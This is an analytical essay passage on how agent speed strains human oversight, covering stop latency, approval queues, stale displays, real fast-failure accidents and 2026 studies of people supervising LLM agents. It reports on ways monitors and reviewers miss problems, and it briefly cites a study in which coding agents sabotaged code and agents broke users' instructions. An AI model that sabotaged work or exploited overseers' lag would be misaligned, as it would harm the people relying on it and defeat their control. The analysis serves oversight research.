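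Advocates of shorter credited times argue that a 30-minute assumption exaggerates the consequences of common, easily recognised faults. That seems fair for a familiar fault with one obvious remedy. But changing the assumption doesn't make operators respond faster, and Lee and colleagues say that engineers would still have to check whether the method suits Korea's operating plants. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers validating and tracking such times as well as calculating them.

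A single number also doesn't show how long slower crews take. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Safety-related operator actions* proposed a computer model, based on simulator exercises, real events and task analysis, that predicts the distribution of times to complete an action correctly. Designers could then estimate how often a crew would miss a given deadline, much as engineers use tail latency for a computer.

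### Why watching reliable automation slows people down

Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Three parts of the time required can then grow:

- **Noticing.** Even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.
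- **Understanding.** An operator who has been controlling a process by hand already knows its recent history. Bainbridge noted that operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, and an emergency takeover allows no such preparation.
- **Acting.** Skills fade without practice, and the automation tends to hand over in the most difficult situations.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments showing that people monitor reliable automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts do this too, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. Suppose a problem triggers no alarm. A person who checks the display every 10 seconds will find it after 5 seconds on average, but if months without a fault have led them to check every 10 minutes, the average delay is 5 minutes.

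Later evidence partly supports this account. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance in normal operation but made it worse after a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who had to watch the road took over in 2.14 s on average, compared with 2.80 s for drivers who didn't have to. A difference remained after adjustment for other conditions, but it doesn't measure complacency alone, because the second group was allowed to look away.

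Other results are less discouraging. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find the same trade-off with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact even when they seldom practised them, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If that holds for other jobs, overseers lose the ability to follow the situation before the ability to work the controls, and a drill that only covers pressing the stop button would miss the main weakness.

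In Wang and Zhou's recordings, drivers often began to brake or steer while the assistance was still on, so people supervising automation can stay alert. But the recordings include only takeovers, so they omit any danger that a driver failed to notice.

### What fits into a second, a few seconds or several minutes

A person can make a rehearsed response to an expected signal in under a second, for example by pressing a stop button when a particular light comes on. An automatic trip can do this faster, so a person adds little unless no sensor can detect the danger. An alert person can brake or steer within a few seconds in a situation they recognise, but may need 10 s or more to regain a full picture of the traffic. Checking an alarm against other instruments or diagnosing a plant fault takes minutes. Human judgement is most valuable in these slower tasks, but a fast process leaves no time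 for them.

Response times measured in the laboratory are probably shorter than those in real oversight. Participants know they are in an experiment and that something will soon happen. In the Department for Transport's study, each automated drive lasted only two to four minutes, which is hardly long enough for participants to become bored. Zhang and colleagues couldn't include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because too few papers reported them. Real operators may also have to deal with several alarms at once, doubt an alarm that has been wrong before, or hesitate to stop a plant because a shutdown is very expensive.

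A company that relies on a person to intervene could measure how long that takes with unannounced drills on ordinary shifts. It would have to time each drill from the start of the simulated fault until the process is safe, and judge the result by the slowest crews.

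## Do faster agents make oversight tools harder to use?

A person who needs 3 s to respond to an alarm needs 3 s however fast the agent works, but a faster agent may make displays, approval prompts and stop buttons harder to use. An agent's speed can cause four problems: more actions take effect before a stop does, displays fall behind, approval requests arrive faster than people can review them, and a late correction can make a process swing further. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

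### Actions that get past the stop

The number of actions that get through before a stop takes effect is

N = r × (T + s),

where r is the number of actions per second, T is the time the person needs to notice the problem and press the button, and s is the time the stop takes to work. At 10 actions a second, with a person who needs 3 s and a stop that takes 0.2 s, N = 10 × 3.2 = 32. At one action a second, only about three would get through.

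An instant stop would prevent only 2 of the 32 actions, while an alarm that let the person respond 1 s sooner would prevent 10. With several agents, the layout of the controls also matters. If five such agents share one stop button, they take 160 actions before they stop. If each has its own button and the person needs another second to reach each additional one, the agents run for 3.2, 4.2, 5.2, 6.2 and 7.2 s and take 260 actions in total.

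Thirty-two draft emails are a nuisance, but a company may never recover 32 payments. The rate limits and holds described earlier reduce r only for the dangerous actions.

### Displays of a state that has passed

A display that was accurate when it last refreshed can mislead an operator if the agent has acted since. If a screen refreshes once a second, an agent that takes 10 actions a second may be up to 10 actions ahead of what the screen shows.

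Supervisors fall much further behind when they rely on written logs, because people read slowly. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. If an agent writes 40 tokens a second and its supervisor reads everything in order at the average speed, after ten minutes the supervisor has read 3,180 tokens, which the agent wrote in its first 80 seconds. The supervisor is then almost nine minutes behind, and by the time they read an error, the agent may have built thousands of tokens of work on it.

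*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers, found that they rarely watched their agents at work. They mostly reviewed the finished output, and some noticed trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that the developers watched so little partly because they gave agents small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. If so, speed made live monitoring seem less worthwhile as well as harder.

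Reading the log later isn't always possible either. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the details are scattered across components that can change or disappear, so a supervisor may never learn why an agent chose a particular tool. The record investigators face can also be enormous. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It covered about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

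### Requests that outrun the reviewer

If 100 requests an hour reach a reviewer who can clear 60, the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After eight hours it holds 320 requests, and a new request joining the queue would wait 5 hours and 20 minutes for an answer.

Delays become a problem well before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because requests tend to arrive in bursts. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrival and review times vary randomly, the average time from request to answer is 1 / (c − a) hours. Here c is the number of requests the reviewer can clear in an hour and a is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 60, the average is 2 minutes when 30 requests arrive each hour, 10 minutes when 54 arrive, and an hour when 59 arrive. Going from 54 to 59 requests an hour makes the average six times as long, which a manager who saw the reviewer keeping up at 54 might not expect.

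Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger in which oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Their framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists this among the failures that can arise when many agents interact. They also warn that some of these failures are beyond the controls of any single organisation. For example, a company may be able to slow its own agents, but not a supplier's agents whose messages create work for the company's reviewers. Because the framework is analytical, it explains how saturation can happen better than it shows how often it does.

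People may switch the prompts off before the queue gets very long. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, since asking could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a command to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

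People can supervise an agent while approving fewer of its actions individually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). Monitoring avoids a queue of actions awaiting approval, but it exposes users to delays in displays and stop buttons.

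### Corrections that arrive too late

Pilots can make an aircraft's motion worse by trying to correct it. This is called pilot-induced oscillation, and it has the same cause as instability in a control loop with too much delay, except that here the delay includes the pilot's reaction time.

Suppose a liquid is 10 °C too hot, and every minute an operator adds enough heating or cooling to remove the whole error shown on the screen. If the reading is up to date, the first correction fixes the temperature. If the reading is two minutes old, the operator keeps cooling after the liquid has reached the right temperature. The liquid is 20 °C too cold by the third minute and 40 °C too hot by the eighth, and the swings keep growing.

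With the same two-minute display delay, an operator who corrected only a quarter of the displayed error each minute would overshoot by about 1.4 °C before the temperature settled. Someone who wants to limit the number of harmful actions should therefore stop the agent as soon as possible, but someone steering a process through a delayed display should make smaller corrections and wait to see their effect. If the process runs faster, the same delay covers more of each swing, and even small corrections may be too large.

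### When stopping is unsafe

A stop button offers little protection when a system has no safe idle state, as with an aircraft in flight. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so halting the software that runs its cooling pumps could make a software fault much more serious.

Other processes are safe before and after a task but not in the middle. Suppose an agent switching a cooling system from one pump to another turns off the first before it starts the second. A stop between those two actions leaves the system with no cooling. An agent stopped while moving €1,000 between accounts may have taken the money from one and not yet paid it into the other.

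Restarting an agent can cause a second error. Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that when software returns an agent to an earlier state, the agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary programs guard against this by giving each request a unique key, so the bank can ignore a duplicate. But an LLM writes the request again from scratch, so a key based on the new version may not match the original key.

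Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of systems with several LLM agents. The error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the median gap before it showed was another 67 per cent of the run. In a 100-step run, the error would enter at step 18 and show at step 85, so a person who stopped the agent then would have 67 steps to check. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. The exact figures are provisional because an LLM annotated the runs and reported high confidence in fewer than half of its records.

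Stopping an agent too early is also a problem. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 1,403 errors by agents that browsed websites and edited documents. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, so a supervisor who stopped the agent at every error would have interrupted unnecessarily about half the time. A supervisor can wait a few seconds to see whether a slow agent recovers, but an agent that takes 10 actions a second will take 10 more for every second the supervisor waits.

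Engineers can reduce the danger by defining safe stopping points and letting the agent finish a group of linked actions before it halts. If a group has up to five actions, at most four more run after the stop, so the total in the earlier example rises from 32 to at most 36. This is usually worthwhile for payments or pump changes, but not when the linked actions are themselves the harm, so the supervisor may also need an immediate stop.

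### Experiments with people who supervise agents

Several studies from 2026 measured how well people supervise LLM agents, mainly in office work and programming. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine, and only the file's history revealed the problem.

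| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Decisions per hour at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 221 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 154 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 93 |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 108 |

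Better-informed reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests but took about twice as long. At 100 requests an hour, reviewers with the log would fall slightly behind, while those with the rearranged version would barely keep up. Adding information clearly seems to help, but the benefit of arranging it better is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals from rearranging was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

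More time for checking also went with better results in a study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This doesn't prove that a longer review finds more defects, since fixing a defect also takes time. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures, so their confidence gave little warning that they had failed.

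A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

Faster review can also create false confidence. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly, using both an ordinary record of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When they correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 s with the new display and 271 s with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy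 hardly changed, at 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary record, a difference of two answers in 48. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record. These estimates are rough because the study was so small.

Long and colleagues studied people who supervise several coding agents at once. Sixteen developers worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes each, one with their ordinary tools and one with a planning screen and a live dashboard. With the new tools, they completed 5.69 of 6 tasks on average instead of 4.19, and ran 3.25 agents at peak instead of 2.31. Their rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 out of 7. Their ratings of their sense of control (3.94 to 4.31) and of how well they redirected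 the agents (3.94 to 4.13) showed no statistically significant change. The developers did not have to review the code, so the results are better evidence about keeping track of agents than about catching their mistakes.

These four experiments show that people miss errors and that careful checking takes time, which implies that a faster agent can overload a reviewer. None of them compared a fast agent with a slow one, so they do not measure how much of the problem comes from speed.

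### Three fast failures

Official investigations of three accidents give a better view of what happens when events outpace people. None of the three involved an LLM agent.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, 2010) traces the fall partly to a program that a large trader started at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

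Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 p.m., the price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent. At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to recover. A person could hardly have diagnosed the fall in five seconds, so if the pause worked, it must have done so by giving buyers time to return. The timing supports automatic pauses but can't prove that this one caused the recovery, because we can't know what would have happened without it. The pause covered only one market, and some shares kept falling after the futures began to rise.

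At the broker Knight Capital, people had to stop a faulty trading system. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. On 1 August 2012, the new orders activated old code on the eighth. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. In roughly 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the system tried to fill 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

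While the staff were looking for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The old code then started on those servers too, which made the losses worse. This is a clear example of a mistaken correction to a fast process, though the mistake was a wrong diagnosis rather than an oscillation. Fast trading increased the losses during each minute of confusion. But slower trading would not have fixed the failure to read the first emails, which arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened.

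The third accident, the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, involved both human operators and automatic protection. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives the timeline from the final report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | The grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also pushed voltages up. |
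| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise at many points in the grid. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to France tripped. |

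Only 22 s passed between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism. The operators had managed the slower oscillations, but the final collapse left them almost no time to act. The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop it. Some automatic trips protected individual plants but made the collapse worse. When a generator disconnected because of high voltage, it stopped absorbing the reactive power that it had been absorbing to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose further for the generators still connected.

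The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the experts recommended automatic voltage control that responds faster than human operators, and found that some conventional power plants had responded late because they relied on manual operations. The blackout therefore supports automatic action on the scale of seconds, provided that engineers have considered the combined effect of all the automatic actions. It is weak evidence on whether the grid would have survived if events had unfolded more slowly, because the investigators found many interacting causes, including a failure to recognise the risk as voltages approached critical levels.

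### How automation could leave people more time

Supporters of fast agents can reply that these problems come from how quickly actions take effect, not from how quickly an agent works. Suppose a plan is due in an hour and nothing happens until a person approves it. An agent that needs 40 minutes to write the plan leaves 20 minutes for the review, while one that needs 5 minutes leaves 55. The faster agent makes oversight easier, as long as the company gives the saved time to the reviewer.

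Automatic pauses can do the same for actions that have already started. If a monitor detects a problem in 0.3 s and the stop takes 0.2 s, an agent that takes 10 actions a second completes 5 actions instead of 32 before it stops. The person can then take ten minutes to decide, if the process can safely wait.

Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind separately from their volunteers. It recorded which files each new file came from, compared each proposed action with the user's instructions, and blocked the action if it violated the instructions or the evidence was incomplete. With one agent, the monitor cut the share of unsafe effects that the agent carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, while interfering slightly with legitimate work. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 checkpoints where the next action would have violated the instructions, so a reviewer who relied on it would have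 missed about 13.

Summaries are a weaker remedy than pauses. They let people read less, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that a good-looking summary can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Warnings can fail too. In an experiment with over 100 developers, cited by Long and colleagues, 94 per cent missed sabotage by a coding agent, and 56 per cent accepted malicious code even when a monitor had warned them about it. A pause at least keeps the action from taking effect while someone reviews it, although a tired reviewer may still approve it.

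On balance, speed seems to make stop buttons, live displays and approval queues harder to use when actions take effect immediately. The case is much weaker when software can hold actions for review, and then the reviewer's workload probably matters more than the agent's speed.

### An experiment that varies speed

To settle the question, researchers would have to change the agent's speed and keep everything else the same. They could record agents at work, add the same errors to each recording, and play the recordings back in a simulator at 0.1, 1 and 10 actions a second. They would randomly assign each participant a speed and one of three tools: a plain log with a stop button, a summary with a stop button, or an automatic pause followed by a human decision. Participants could change the outcome by stopping the simulated agent, and some tasks would include points where stopping it causes damage.

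The study should mainly measure the harm done per error, including harm from badly timed stops. If speed itself weakens oversight, harm should rise with speed whichever tool people use. If automatic pauses solve the problem, harm should barely change with speed in the groups that have them. To separate the effect of a faster pace from that of a larger workload, researchers would need one version in which every group sees the same number of actions and another in which every group works for the same length of time.

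Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those so far. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 460 independent decisions on unsafe requests for each interface. Hossain and colleagues had 120, which were less informative than independent decisions because each person made several. Errors would also have to be rare and the sessions long, so that participants were no more alert than people on an ordinary shift.
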